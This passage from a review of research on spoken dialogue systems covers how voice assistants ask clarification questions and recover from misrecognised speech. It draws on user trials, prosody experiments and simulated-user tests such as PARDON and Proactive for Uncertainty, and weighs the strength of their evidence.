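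Bahrami also concludes that three options work best and that users don't mind being asked. The evidence for three options is weak. It comes from the pleasantness ratings of the five intermediate speakers, who had at most 65 interactions between them, divided among all the response types. The experiment didn't test lists of two or four meanings, so it can show at most that these listeners preferred three short options to five, or to a single suggestion.

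*Is That Clear?*, a text-based study, gives some support to the claim that people don't mind questions. Participants who had answered a language model's clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also saw less need to double-check its responses, which may help explain why they caught fewer of its errors.

### When the user remembers the wrong detail

Sometimes the assistant hears every word correctly but finds no match because the user has misremembered something. In one of Bahrami's examples, a user asks for a film in which Maggie Smith plays a creepy woman, but the actual film doesn't fit that description. Asking the user to repeat the request would only produce the same mistake.

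In the thesis's second experiment, 12 people each completed 14 tasks of this kind, with four types of response. The system could say that it didn't know, silently change a detail and answer, begin with an apology ("Sorry, I don't know that one, but...") or offer the correction positively ("You probably mean..."). Some corrections changed the false detail and others changed a correct one.

*Clarifying False Memories in Voice-based Search* (2019) reports that users were more satisfied when the system told them that it had made a correction and what it had changed. They even preferred a failed correction to "I don't know". Tone also mattered, and Bahrami recommends the positive wording. "You probably mean..." lets users object without having to answer a question first, as an implicit confirmation does.

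The experiment assumed that the system could already detect a false memory, which is itself hard. The preference for failed corrections also comes from searches, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds. It may not hold for commands such as deleting a file, where a mistake can do much more harm.

### How many options to offer

These results conflict with a fixed limit of three options because remembering a list and choosing from a menu are different tasks. People remember long lists badly, but in the menu experiments they needed to remember only one item. Splitting a menu also forces callers through more steps. A clarification request limited to three options avoids these extra steps if only three readings are plausible, but not if the assistant leaves out the reading the user wanted.

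The rule for when to ask can be extended to how many names to read out. Suppose, with invented figures, that each name takes 1 second to read out, and that if the name the cook wants is missing, she loses 5 seconds saying so and hearing the rest. Adding a name then saves time on average only if the chance that she wants it is more than one in five. If four Peters are equally likely, the assistant should read out all four names. If their chances are 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, it should read out the two most likely and add "or someone else?"

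The calculation gives every second equal weight, so it leaves out the strain of comparing options. It works for names, which the listener only has to recognise. With flights or insurance policies, each added option makes the earlier ones harder to remember, so a shorter list makes sense even if more people then need to hear a second set of options.

The example of the four Peters also shows how the form of the question matters. The table gives the average number of questions needed, assuming that the assistant starts with the most likely names, understands every answer and works out the last name by elimination.

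| Form of question | Example | Four equally likely names | Chances of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Peter Novak?" | 2.25 | 1.55 |
| Two-way choice | "Peter Novak or Peter Hall?" | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Full list | "Peter Novak, Hall, Singh or Brandt?" | 1 | 1 |
| Open question | "Which Peter?" | 1, if her answer identifies him | 1, if her answer identifies him |

A yes-or-no question requires the user to remember almost nothing, and the recogniser has to distinguish only a few likely answers. It works well when one interpretation is much more likely than the others or the room is noisy. A two-way choice is nearly as easy to remember and usually quicker, but the two names have to sound different. "Peter Hall" and "Peter Hull" are easy to confuse, like "thirteen" and "thirty".

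"Which Peter?" is short, and the cook doesn't have to remember anything to answer it because she already knows whom she wants to call. It also identifies the doubtful word, unlike an open request such as "Sorry?" It can fail if she answers "Peter from work" and her contacts list doesn't include workplaces. This kind of question works better for people than for services, because a user asked "Which music service?" may not know which ones the assistant can use.

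Wolters and colleagues describe an appointment system by Zajicek and others that replaced lists with questions beginning "when" or "where". Of the six older adults who tried it, four booked an appointment on their own and a fifth with an experimenter's guidance. They complained mainly about recognition errors and unhelpful attempts to recover from them. An assistant can combine questions and lists by asking "Which Peter?" first and reading out names only if the answer doesn't identify the person.

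### Keeping the wording short

Shorter wording saves time on any kind of question, and people may find it easier to follow. Haas, Rietzler and colleagues (2022), in *Keep it Short*, compared three styles of reply in an online experiment. They recruited 72 people who already used voice assistants and excluded one for inconsistent answers. Each participant made eight common requests, such as asking for the weather or setting a reminder, and heard a reply to each in all three styles. For a timer, the replies were:

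| Style | Reply to a request for a ten-minute timer | Preferred it for timers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation only | "Okay." | 24% |
| Keywords | "Timer, 10 minutes" | 37% |
| Full sentence | "Okay, I set a timer to 10 minutes. Starting now." | 39% |

Across all requests, full sentences lasted a median of 4.03 seconds, keyword replies 2.38 seconds and the shortest replies 1.13 seconds. Participants favoured keyword replies for five of the eight requests, full sentences for news and timers, and the shortest reply only for changing the page's background colour, where the result was immediately visible. Younger participants tended to prefer shorter replies, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

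For timers, participants rated "Okay" as less helpful and useful than either of the longer replies. This makes sense, because users can't tell from "Okay" whether the assistant heard "ten". The keyword reply includes the number and omits words that carry no information, but participants still rated the full sentence as more natural and likeable, and slightly more useful.

Participants rated a reply only after the assistant had recognised their request correctly. They never asked for thirteen minutes and heard "Timer, thirty minutes", so the experiment can't show which style of reply makes errors easiest to notice. Haas and colleagues also tested replies, not questions, so their results only suggest that an assistant could ask "Timer, thirteen minutes?" without annoying people.

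*Understanding User Preferences of Voice Assistant Answer Structures* (2024) found that people asking about their own health data considered full sentences less ambiguous than shorter answers and just as efficient, even though full sentences took the longest. By contrast, in a pilot of *REMORA* (2026), an assistant that helps people recall everyday details such as where they left an object, short answers were much easier to use than long ones. Short wording works when the listener knows what it refers to. The cook knows what "thirteen" means a second after she says it, but may not if the assistant asks about it much later.

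*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, includes brevity in its scoring. Its guidelines call for two to four sentences per turn and for summarizing long lists instead of reading them in full. But a summary isn't always enough for a clarification request. "You have several Peters" helps the cook only if the assistant then lets her say which one she means.

### How to say "Red?"

The shortest way for a system to check a word it may have misheard is to repeat it, as in "Red?" Listeners must judge from the voice alone whether this is a question, and might take it to mean "OK, red", "Did you say red?" or "Do you really mean red?" Skantze suspected this kind of confusion when users of HIGGINS, his navigation system, left many of these fragments unanswered.

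Edlund, House and Skantze (2005), in *The effects of prosodic features on the interpretation of clarification ellipses*, tested whether pitch can separate the three. Listeners heard short exchanges in Swedish in which a person mentioned a coloured building and a synthetic voice repeated the colour. The voice's pitch rose to a peak and fell again. The experimenters placed the peak early, in the middle or late in the word, in steps of 100 milliseconds (ms), and gave it a height of 130 or 160 hertz. They also varied the length of the word. With three colours (blue, red and yellow), this made 36 versions. Listeners then chose what the computer had meant:

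| Pitch peak | What listeners understood |
|---|---|
| Early and low | "OK, red." |
| Late and high | "Did you say red?" |
| In the middle and high | "Do you really mean red?" |

The length of the word made no significant difference.

People don't usually respond to a question by choosing a paraphrase of it, so Skantze, House and Edlund checked in 2006 whether intonation also changes how people respond. Ten Swedish speakers named colours that lay between two others, such as a purple shown between red and blue. They believed a computer was learning how they saw colours, but a hidden person told the system which colour they had said. When a participant said "red", the system sometimes repeated the word with one of the three intonations.

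The answers were nearly always a short "yes" or "mm", but their timing differed. Participants took 591 ms on average to respond to the version that meant "OK, red", 634 ms to "Did you say red?" and 976 ms to "Do you really mean red?" Skantze and colleagues suggest that people can quickly confirm what they said but need longer to reconsider whether it was right. Two annotators listened to the answers and tried to work out which version had come before each one. They agreed only about half the time, but when they did, they were right significantly more often than chance.

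So people do react to the difference, at least in Swedish. The study by Rodríguez and Schlangen suggests something similar for German, where speakers checking a word tended to use a rising tone. English intonation may need its own tests. The colour task also made "Do you really mean red?" unusually plausible, since purple is arguably not red. Few people setting a kitchen timer would expect to be asked whether they really meant thirteen minutes.

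Even carefully designed intonation didn't guarantee an answer. Two of the ten participants never responded to the repeated words or murmurs, and the other eight stayed silent on 51 of 294 occasions. Silence is harmless after "OK, red", but after a real question the assistant can't tell whether it means yes. "Did you say thirteen?" is three syllables longer than "Thirteen?" and makes it clear that the user is supposed to answer. The shorter version is reasonable when a mistake would be easy to undo, or when the assistant will ask again if the user doesn't answer.

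### Putting the options on a screen

A screen removes most of these difficulties. The cook can look over the four Peters without having to remember them, and tap one without the risk of being misheard. She can also ignore the question more easily. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that people using a search engine can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results below it. A voice system can't present both at once, so at each step it has to either ask or answer.

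Users can also take in extra options faster on a screen than by ear. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) examined two collections of search-engine questions with suggested answers and found that users were least satisfied with questions that offered only two answers. Satisfaction was highest with three answers in one collection and five in the other, but it differed little among numbers above two. Two suggestions often didn't cover what the searcher wanted. A spoken choice between two options has the same weakness, but adding a third or fourth takes more of the listener's time.

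In *Hear Me Out* (2023), people judged whether passages were relevant to a search. Whether they heard or read the passages affected how long they took and how frustrated they felt, but had no significant effect on their accuracy. A screen may therefore mostly save time and effort rather than improve people's choices. The format also matters. In *Creating Opportunities* (2025), older adults who helped design a health app found tables clear on the screen but hard to understand when the app read them aloud, and one disliked hearing the numbers in long lists.

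A system can also split its output between voice and screen. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that speaking to an assistant led people to state more preferences and request more actions, but also to feel more burdened, especially because the assistant's feedback was spoken too. It suggests using visual cues for some of that feedback. In *VoCa* (2026), the assistant can write on a shared canvas while it talks, and one participant used this to get Dutch phrases and their English equivalents in writing.

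The visual aid doesn't have to be electronic. Wolters and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharit and others in which older people used telephone menus more successfully when they had a diagram of the menu's structure. Wolters and colleagues add that some telephone health services may give patients a small card with the rating scale printed on it.

Many smart speakers don't have a screen, and some users can't see one. A cook may have flour on her hands or a phone in the next room, and a driver has to take her eyes off the road to read. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) describes an assistant for practical tasks that works with or without a display. It breaks instructions into shorter steps and leaves out inessential details, which matters most for people who can only listen.

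An assistant with a display may not be able to detect whether anyone is looking at it. A cook facing the stove can't answer "Which of these?" If the assistant instead asks "Which Peter?" and shows the four names, she can answer whether or not she looks at the display.

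## Trials of dialogue systems with real users

Even a well-timed, memorable clarification request can fail to recover what the user said. Testing whether it succeeds requires a working system, a user with a task to finish, and a speech recogniser that may misrecognise the answer. In the most detailed trial of this kind, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) gave a room-booking system ten ways to respond when it could not interpret a caller. For about half of the callers, the system chose among the ten at random. This allowed a nearly fair comparison of the responses, whereas an ordinary system uses each one only where its designer thought it would work.

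### Ten ways to recover

Forty-six people, mostly undergraduates and university staff, phoned the system and tried to complete up to ten booking scenarios each in 40 minutes. Bohus and Rudnicky presented the scenarios as pictures so that callers would not copy the wording of the instructions. Over 449 calls, the recogniser's word error rate was 26%. The system could not interpret 17% of turns and misinterpreted 13.5%. The 34 native speakers of English completed 85% of their tasks, compared with 44% for the 12 non-native speakers.

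Recognition errors caused 62% of the non-understandings. About 30% came from requests that the system could not have handled even with a perfect transcript, such as "I need a room for Monday or Tuesday", because it had no way to process "or". Most of the rest were endpointing errors. The system also rejected any interpretation with a low confidence score. As a result, in 17% of the cases where it told callers that it had not understood, or otherwise tried to recover, it had interpreted them correctly.

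Calls with more of these failures were more likely to end in a failed booking. In a statistical model of the calls, the predicted chance of success fell from 90% to 52% as the share of non-understandings rose from 10% to 30% of turns. A misunderstanding did 2.24 times as much damage as a non-understanding, which fits a rule of thumb among designers that misunderstandings are twice as harmful.

The table shows how often the system correctly understood the caller's next turn after each response. In the examples, the system has just failed to understand the answer to "Would you like a small room or a large one?"

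| Response | What the caller heard | Next turn understood |
|---|---|---|
| Move on | A suggested room, and a question about whether to book it | 64.4% |
| Full help | The state of the booking, the purpose of the question and some possible answers | 58.5% |
| Short list of answers | "You can say 'I want a small room'", and so on | 56.5% |
| Same question again | "Would you like a small room or a large room?" | 49.2% |
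| Longer list of answers | The purpose of the question, then the possible answers | 48.6% |
| Request to rephrase | "Can you please try to rephrase that?" | 48.6% |
| Question in more detail | An apology and a fuller version of the question | 37.7% |
| Notice of failure | "Sorry, I'm not sure I understood what you said" | 35.7% |
| Request to repeat | "Can you please repeat that?" | 33.7% |
| Silence | Nothing | 31.2% |

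The order is somewhat uncertain because the system used each response only 46 to 90 times. Bohus and Rudnicky found no reliable differences among the top three or among the bottom four, but the three in the middle did significantly better than the bottom four. Offering sample answers probably helped because callers didn't know what the system could process and seldom tried to find out. The researchers had told them they could say "Help" at any time, but callers did so in only 7 of 226 calls.

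### Why a repetition can fail for the same reason

Asking a caller to repeat something helps after a passing noise, such as a slammed door. But if the system has no rule for "erase reservation", it will fail on those words however clearly the caller says them. Repeating the words also doesn't change the caller's accent, so a recogniser that handles that accent badly may fail again.

Repeating an utterance can even make it harder to recognise. Bohus and Rudnicky found, as others had before them, that an error in one turn makes an error in the next more likely. They suggest that callers become frustrated as errors pile up and that their speech then fits the recogniser's models less well.

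Callers often didn't do what the system asked. When asked to repeat themselves, only 31% said the same thing again. When asked to rephrase, 64% did, but just as many rephrased when the system only said that it had not understood. The system did not reliably understand rephrased replies better than repeated ones. It understood replies most often (63%) when callers changed the content of what they said, which 52% did after the system moved on to a different question.

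Moving on avoids the original difficulty, much as Skantze's human operators did when they asked about the user's surroundings. Its success rate overstates how well it works, though, because a clear "yes" to a new question counts as a recovery even if the system still doesn't know whether the caller wanted a small room. The system could also move on only where it had another way to reach the same goal. A kitchen assistant that misses the number of minutes can't move on, because it needs a number to set a timer.

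### Choosing a response to suit the failure

For the other callers, Bohus himself chose the response. He listened to the call, saw the recogniser's output and had one or two seconds to pick one of the ten options. The rest of the system stayed the same.

| | Native speakers, random choice | Native speakers, human choice | Non-native speakers, random choice | Non-native speakers, human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
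| Tasks completed | 85.2% | 85.2% | 31.6% | 57.4% |
| Next turn understood | 56.4% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| Word error rate in the next turn | 35.7% | 26.6% | 55.7% | 46.4% |

The human's choices significantly lowered the word error rate for both groups, but significantly improved task completion only for non-native speakers. That gain is large, but it comes from 12 people divided between the two conditions, so one or two unusually able callers could have affected it considerably. User satisfaction did not improve in either group.

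The clearest result was for the request to repeat. The system understood the next turn after 53.0% of these requests when Bohus chose their timing, compared with 33.7% when the timing was random. He also used this response more than any other. The wording was the same in both conditions, so the request's poor result in the first table reflects its timing more than its phrasing.

Counting recovered turns ignores how long the recovery took, and a full help message takes much longer to say than "Can you please repeat that?" Bohus and Rudnicky therefore also calculated

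Recovery efficiency = 7.81(*C* − *tc*) − 7.19(*I* − *ti*)

Here *C* and *I* are the numbers of correct and incorrect pieces of information that the system took from the caller's reply, and *t* is the time since the failure. *c* and *i* are the average rates at which the system picked up each kind of information during recoveries. A slow response therefore has to gain more information to get the same score. The weights come from a model of how each kind of information affected task success. For non-native speakers, the human's choices raised the average score from −1.90 to −0.34.

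A working system can't use Bohus's method, which relied on a person hearing what callers had said. It has to infer why it failed to understand from signs such as the noise level, the number of words and how many turns have already failed. Bohus and Rudnicky used such signs to predict whether each of ten responses would succeed, and did better than a constant guess for five of them. When Bohus's choice matched the one the predictions favoured, the system understood the caller's next turn 69.8% of the time, compared with 50.1% across all his choices. But the choices may have matched mainly in easy cases.

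*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) describes a later trial of the idea in a deployed system. The system estimated each response's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate was. It mostly used responses that had worked, but still tried others whose estimates were less certain. It learned a more effective policy in a relatively short time. More recent work, such as *Proactive for Uncertainty*, also tries to match the question to the cause of the error.

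### What has changed since 2005

The room-booking system's dictionary had 1,049 words, and its users had one narrow task. Now that language models interpret requests, fewer repetitions should fail because of their wording. Bohus and Rudnicky also paid participants for every scenario they completed, which gave them a reason to persist through errors that might make an ordinary user hang up. The payments also discouraged them from abandoning a request for an easier one, as callers to an earlier travel-planning system had often done.

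The mix of failures is different when a microphone can open by accident. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch assistant that supports older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. It fell back on a generic response to 6–7% of requests. The researchers collected six months of these cases, removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 3,030:

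| What the assistant had picked up | Share |
|---|---|
| Background noise or speech not meant for it | 70.6% |
| A clear request for something it could do | 24.1% |
| A clear request for something it could not do | 3.4% |
| A vague request, or several at once | 1.9% |

The assistant shouldn't respond to most of these with a question. It should stay silent when nobody is talking to it and carry out clear requests that it supports. The ten room-booking strategies didn't have to handle this much accidental speech, because people telephoned that system on purpose. Schneider and colleagues left out answers given in the middle of a conversation, so their figures don't show how often the assistant failed to understand a reply to its own question.

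### When the aim is an enjoyable conversation

Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander (2012), in *Recovering from Non-Understanding Errors in a Conversational Dialogue System*, tested recovery with a museum guide, where an unanswered question matters less than it does to someone who needs a meeting room. The 58 participants used a robot tour guide's dialogue software on a laptop, talking to it for 10 to 15 minutes about three exhibits at the University of Edinburgh. If three questions passed without a real failure, the system discarded what it had recognised, so that all participants experienced failures at a similar rate.

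After a failure, the system could ask the visitor to repeat the question, offer more information about the exhibit, let the visitor choose between two topics such as the sculptor and his work, or pretend it had forgotten to mention an interesting fact. Fourteen people got a mixture of all four responses, 29 got either the choice of topics or the pretence, and 15 got only requests to repeat. When the system ran out of prepared material, it went back to asking visitors to repeat themselves.

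Participants rated communication, which covered how well the system seemed to understand them and how smoothly the conversation flowed, significantly higher with the mixture than with either alternative. They also rated the mixture significantly higher than a single way of moving on for enjoyment and freedom from frustration, but its advantage over asking for repetitions on these two measures was not significant after Henderson and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.05, against a threshold of 0.015). Ratings of the system's intelligence and helpfulness did not differ significantly.

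This is weaker support for moving on than it first appears, because the groups that heard only one way of moving on did not do significantly better than the group that heard only requests to repeat. Variety may therefore have mattered as much as moving on. People also asked fewer questions with the mixture because the system did more of the talking, which left fewer chances for anything to go wrong.

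The responses users enjoy can differ from those that help them complete a task. A visitor who asks what a sculpture represents may be happy to hear how the artist cast bronze, but someone booking a room for Thursday isn't helped by a pleasant remark about the projector if the system still has the wrong day. Henderson and colleagues found that participants' enjoyment was unrelated to whether they understood what the system was doing after an error, whereas earlier research on task-based systems had found that people succeed more often when the system makes its state clear. A voice assistant used for both chat and tasks would need to identify which it was doing before changing the subject.

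### Asking about the right thing and the wrong thing

For a practical task, asking the user directly about what is unclear may work better than moving on. Krum, Holzapfel and Waibel tested this with a household robot's dialogue system in *Clarification Questions to Improve Dialogue Flow and Speech Recognition*. In one example, the user asks the robot to set the table, and it asks for how many people. The user answers "For two persons please", but the recogniser transcribes this as "Put two glasses please", which looks like a new command. The older version of the system would repeat its last question, while the new version asks whether the user really wants it to put glasses somewhere.

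With the new version, users completed 81% of the goals they started, in an average of three turns, compared with 65% in five turns with the older version. They also rated the new version as more natural. The trial included only seven people and 38 conversations, and Krum and colleagues reported no significance tests. Still, the result fits the preference for specific questions found in recordings of human conversation.

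How well a specific question works depends on how accurately the system has identified what went wrong. In an example from *Detecting Inappropriate Clarification Requests in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Liu, Sloan and colleagues, 2014), a user says "We are going to put you in a hyperbaric chamber." The system recognises "hyper" but not the rest, asks "Put you in a high what?" and requests another word for "perbaric". Liu and colleagues wanted a system to detect a bad question from the user's answer and try a different one.

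In a laboratory, 17 native speakers of American English read sentences aloud from a screen and each answered 114 clarification requests that the researchers had written in advance. The simulated system could ask speakers to confirm a sentence, to spell, rephrase or supply part of it, or to choose between two meanings of a word. One type of request asked speakers to both supply the missing part and rephrase it. The researchers made 63% of the 1,938 requests deliberately inappropriate. For example, some asked for a synonym of a person's name, or for the spelling of "dole out punishment" as if it were a name.

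The researchers then trained a decision tree, which classifies each case through a series of simple tests, on transcripts of the answers. Its features were:

- single words and pairs of words
- pairs of grammatical categories
- counts of words in categories such as negation and emotion
- the proportion of function words, such as "the" and "of"
- the number of letters spelled out
- the type of request that the system had made

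The classifier labelled 88.5% of the requests correctly. Always answering "inappropriate" would have been correct for 63.2% of them, and using only the type of request for 73.7%. The type of request was the most important feature, and removing it lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. It mattered this much partly because the researchers counted every confirmation question as appropriate.

Answers were easy to classify when speakers corrected the system, as in "It is not a name, it is a phrase", but hard when they ignored the bad question and gave the information the system needed. For example, one speaker answered "Put you in a high what?" with "Hyperbaric chamber". The classifier could not distinguish this from an answer to a good question, but the system may not need to detect its mistake here, since it still received the right words.

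The 88.5% figure is a poor forecast of how the classifier would perform in a real assistant, for several reasons. The classifier worked from transcripts of what people said, not from a recogniser's output, and the speakers had no stake in the sentences they read. On average, eight or nine people answered each prepared request, and the researchers describe ordinary cross-validation, so answers to the same request probably appeared in both the training and the test data. One of the first five tests in the decision tree concerned words about eating and drinking, which suggests that the classifier had learned something about the subject of particular sentences.

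Inappropriate requests should also be much rarer in normal use. If only one request in ten were inappropriate and the classifier were 88.5% accurate on both appropriate and inappropriate requests, fewer than half of its warnings would be correct. A system that asked again after every warning would often question a good answer.

People's faces seem to be an even weaker sign of a mistake than their words. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) used 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes to 40 people and made scripted mistakes, such as interrupting or saying something irrelevant. After each exchange, people pressed a button to show whether they had noticed a mistake. Models that analysed silent video of their faces did no better than chance at predicting the button presses. Seventeen human viewers classified 56% of a sample of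 20 clips correctly, less than the 70% they would have scored by answering "no mistake" every time. The participants knew that the mistakes had no consequences, and the viewers watched without sound, so people may give clearer signs when a real task goes wrong. If they don't, an assistant will have to ask whether its last question made sense or wait for the user to object.

### Trials with language-model voice agents

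Recent trials with real users show more about where spoken exchanges break down than about which questions repair them. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), survey respondents answered an AI interviewer's questions by text or voice. Among voice respondents, 55.6% reported no difficulty giving answers, compared with 79.4% of text respondents. The gap was smaller for receiving questions, at 72.4% for voice and 83.1% for text. Some voice respondents complained that the interviewer replied too soon or too late. These figures include people who abandoned the interview. They suggest that a spoken question burdens users beyond the time it takes to hear, since people had the most trouble answering.

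*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that in its first wave of calls, the respondent and the AI interviewer sometimes each waited for the other to speak, a failure that a text interface would make obvious. After a clarification request, such a deadlock is worse than a wrong guess, because the user doesn't know that the assistant is waiting. Before the second wave, the developers improved recognition and comprehension. People in that wave told human callers that the interviewer felt more natural and understood them better, but only 24 people took part in this follow-up.

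Trials that vary whether an assistant checks its understanding can also vary other things at the same time. *Beyond Words* (2026) recruited 49 people for a comparison of assistants with contrasting personalities. A warm assistant asked users to confirm a reminder that it might have misheard, while an emotionless one created the reminder without checking. If people preferred the warm assistant, the reason might have been its warmth rather than its question.

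Home recordings can capture what people do after an error when no experimenter is watching. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* reports a four-week study in which 15 people aged 66 to 94 had Amazon smart speakers at home, with a ChatGPT-powered assistant added for the last two weeks. The researchers also recorded the ten seconds after each of 2,552 exchanges to capture how users reacted and tried to recover from errors. They suggest that assistants could prevent and manage errors better by combining these spoken reactions with a language model's ability to use context.

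## Tests with simulated users and recorded speech

Trials with real callers take a lot of work and produce little evidence about each question. In the 449 calls that Bohus and Rudnicky collected, the system used one of its ten responses only 46 times. With a simulated user, a program that plays the user's part, researchers can run the same conversation as often as they like. But they have to decide what the simulated user says and how well the system recognizes it, and those decisions affect the results.

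Three tests from 2026 differ in these decisions. *Proactive for Uncertainty* and PARDON, a system built by Parashar and colleagues, deal with words that the recogniser got wrong. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests an in-car assistant on requests whose meaning is unclear even though the words are clear.

| Test | Where the reply comes from | How it reaches the system |
|---|---|---|
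| *Proactive for Uncertainty* | GPT-5.2, which knows the correct sentence | A clean synthetic voice, then the recogniser |
| Parashar and colleagues | The speaker's original words | A recording from a close microphone or a synthetic voice, then the recogniser |
| Kirmayr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, which follows a script | Text |

No real person answered a clarification request in any of them.

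### Matching the question to the cause

*Proactive for Uncertainty* adds small detectors to an existing recogniser, which itself stays unchanged. Three of them look for different kinds of error:

| Detector | Training examples | What the system asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sound | Words that changed when the researchers distorted a clean recording | A repetition, perhaps closer to the microphone or somewhere quieter |
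| Unfamiliar words | Words that the recogniser got wrong even in a clean recording | An explanation or a spelling |
| Missing words | Words that disappeared when the researchers distorted a clean recording | The missing part |

A fourth detector predicts what kind of distortion is present, such as noise or an echo. If a word sets off several detectors, the system treats it as unfamiliar, because repeating an unfamiliar word wouldn't help. A language model then writes the question. The system transcribes and checks the reply in the same way, and can ask up to three times.

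Ordinary confidence scores work badly on unfamiliar words because a recogniser can give a wrong word a high score. In clean recordings of financial conference calls, the new detector found 57.96% of the wrong words, compared with 23.66% for a confidence score based on how widely the recogniser spread its probability. Both wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct words. If these false alarms were independent, a perfectly recognised six-word command would trigger a needless question about one time in five.

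The detectors had also trained on other recordings from the same collection of financial calls. Their advantage was less consistent on unfamiliar material:

| Recordings | Wrong words found by the detectors | Wrong words found by the confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Financial calls, clean | 58.0% | 23.7% |
| Accented English, clean | 39.4% | 13.3% |
| Financial calls, distorted | 52.3% | 41.6% |
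| News read aloud (not used in training) | 29.7% | 7.4% |
| Podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube (not used in training) | 29.7% | 26.0% |

On two small sets of 100 spoken instructions each, the detectors won one comparison and lost the other.

### What the questions gained

To find out whether asking helps, Peng and colleagues compared the system with a method that asks nothing. In that method, a language model sees the recogniser's four best guesses and writes a corrected transcript. The figures are word error rates:

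| Recordings | First transcript | Corrected without asking | After up to three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.57% | 17.08% | 12.12% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.08% | 5.84% | 4.72% |
| News read aloud | 4.23% | 3.78% | 3.77% |

Questions removed 31% of the errors in the noisy calls and 22% in the accented speech. For news read aloud, they did no better than the silent correction. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the list of guesses, which often lacks the right words when speech is noisy or accented, so only the user can supply them. The cook's case is different, since "thirteen" and "thirty" are both on the list and the recipe might show which is right.

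The 31% figure depends on unusually clear replies, because the simulated user answered in a clean synthetic voice even though the original calls were noisy. For accented speech, Peng and colleagues tested the effect of this by copying the original speaker's voice for the replies. The final error rate rose from 4.72% to 5.15%, which removed about a third of the gain. They made no similar adjustment for noise, where a real reply would often be as hard to hear as the command. When they passed the replies to the system as text instead of speech, the noisy calls improved by over 45% rather than about 30%, so roughly a third of the possible benefit was lost to mishearing even with a clean voice.

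Spelling isn't always enough either. When a user spelled out the slang word "dunzo," from the sentence "We were dunzo," the system returned "Zoe."

Detecting an error mattered more than identifying its cause. In the noisy calls, when the system misidentified the cause, it still achieved about 60% of the improvement it made when it was right. Utterances whose errors were missed by every detector didn't improve, because the system never asked about them. The groups may differ in other ways, such as how badly noise had damaged the utterances, so the 60% doesn't isolate the effect of the question. Still, a designer with limited time should probably work on detection first.

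The study did not account for the burden that questions place on users, and some of its questions would be tiring to hear. In its main example of success, three questions cut the error rate of a long remark about bank lending from 41.0% to 2.4%. In the first, which was about 50 words long, the system asked the speaker to repeat one part, suggested moving closer to the microphone, asked whether "auto reserves" was right, and requested a spelling if it wasn't. A language model can reply to all of this at once, but a person who had heard it once would struggle. GPT-5.2 also judged 141 of the system's questions and rated about 60% as natural and about 60% as effective. It gave most of its worst ratings to questions about missing words, for which the system has no transcript to refer to.

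### Asking only when a repetition would help

PARDON processes continuous speech and interrupts to ask for a repetition only where it predicts that one would help. Parashar and colleagues trained it on meetings and dinner parties recorded both by a microphone across the room and by one close to each speaker. The same recogniser transcribed both recordings. PARDON learns to ask where the two transcripts differ, because better sound would have changed the result, and not to ask where both contain the same wrong word.

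Comparing the transcripts does not always show where an error occurred. If the close version contains "that that is" and the distant one "that is", either "that" could be the missing one. PARDON uses every plausible alignment of the two transcripts and divides the error between the possible places according to their probabilities.

For each piece of a word, the trained system estimates the probability *e* that a repetition would fix an error there, the probability *d* that such an error consists of missing words, and the number *l* of words missing. The expected number of errors that a repetition would fix is

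*m* = *e*[(1 − *d*) + *dl*]

A wrong or extra word counts as one error, and a gap counts as many errors as it has missing words.

PARDON then weighs these gains against two penalties, one for each repeated word and one for each interruption. It keeps a running total, adding each word's expected gain and subtracting the penalty for repeating that word, with a minimum of zero. It interrupts once the total has fallen from its peak by the amount of the interruption penalty. The table shows an invented example in which the cook dictates a recipe, with a penalty of 0.5 for each repeated word and 1 for each interruption.

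| | add | two | cups | of | flour | and | stir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors a repetition would fix | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The total rises above zero at "two" and peaks at "of". By "stir" it has fallen by 1.3, so PARDON interrupts and asks, "I didn't catch what you said between 'add' and 'flour and'. Could you repeat it?" Waiting for the total to fall keeps PARDON from interrupting while the sound is still bad, but by then the cook has moved on by three words and has to think back.

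PARDON's question quotes up to two words from each side of the gap to show the speaker where to start and stop. Once the speaker replies, a language model is allowed to rewrite only the doubtful stretch, so a bad correction can't spread to the rest of the transcript. In one case, the recogniser had written "We have the number buttons, I guess", and PARDON asked what came before "the number". The speaker had said "leave out", so the repair reversed the meaning of the sentence.

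### How many interruptions the accuracy costs

Detection remains the weak point. When Parashar and colleagues set their detector so that 70% of its flags were correct, it found 32.5% of the fixable errors in one set of meetings and 39.4% in another, compared with 25.3% and 25.9% for the best earlier method. On the smaller of the two dinner-party collections, their detector found only 10%, slightly fewer than a plain confidence score did.

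In this study, the burden of answering is the number of interruptions per minute plus a twentieth of the number of repeated words per minute. At a burden of 6, PARDON removed 23% of the errors from the first set of meetings when a synthetic voice gave the replies, and 16% when the replies came from close-microphone recordings. The dinner parties were much harder, with an initial word error rate of 64% compared with 30% for the meetings. At a burden of 7, PARDON removed 18% of their errors with the synthetic voice and 13% with the recordings. The largest reduction in the study was 24%.

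The lower figures are the better guide to real use. Close recordings include hesitations and other people's voices, which synthetic speech lacks. Tests with these recordings still overstate the system's performance, because the recordings contain the words the speaker said the first time, and someone who is asked to repeat a phrase may reword it or correct only part of it.

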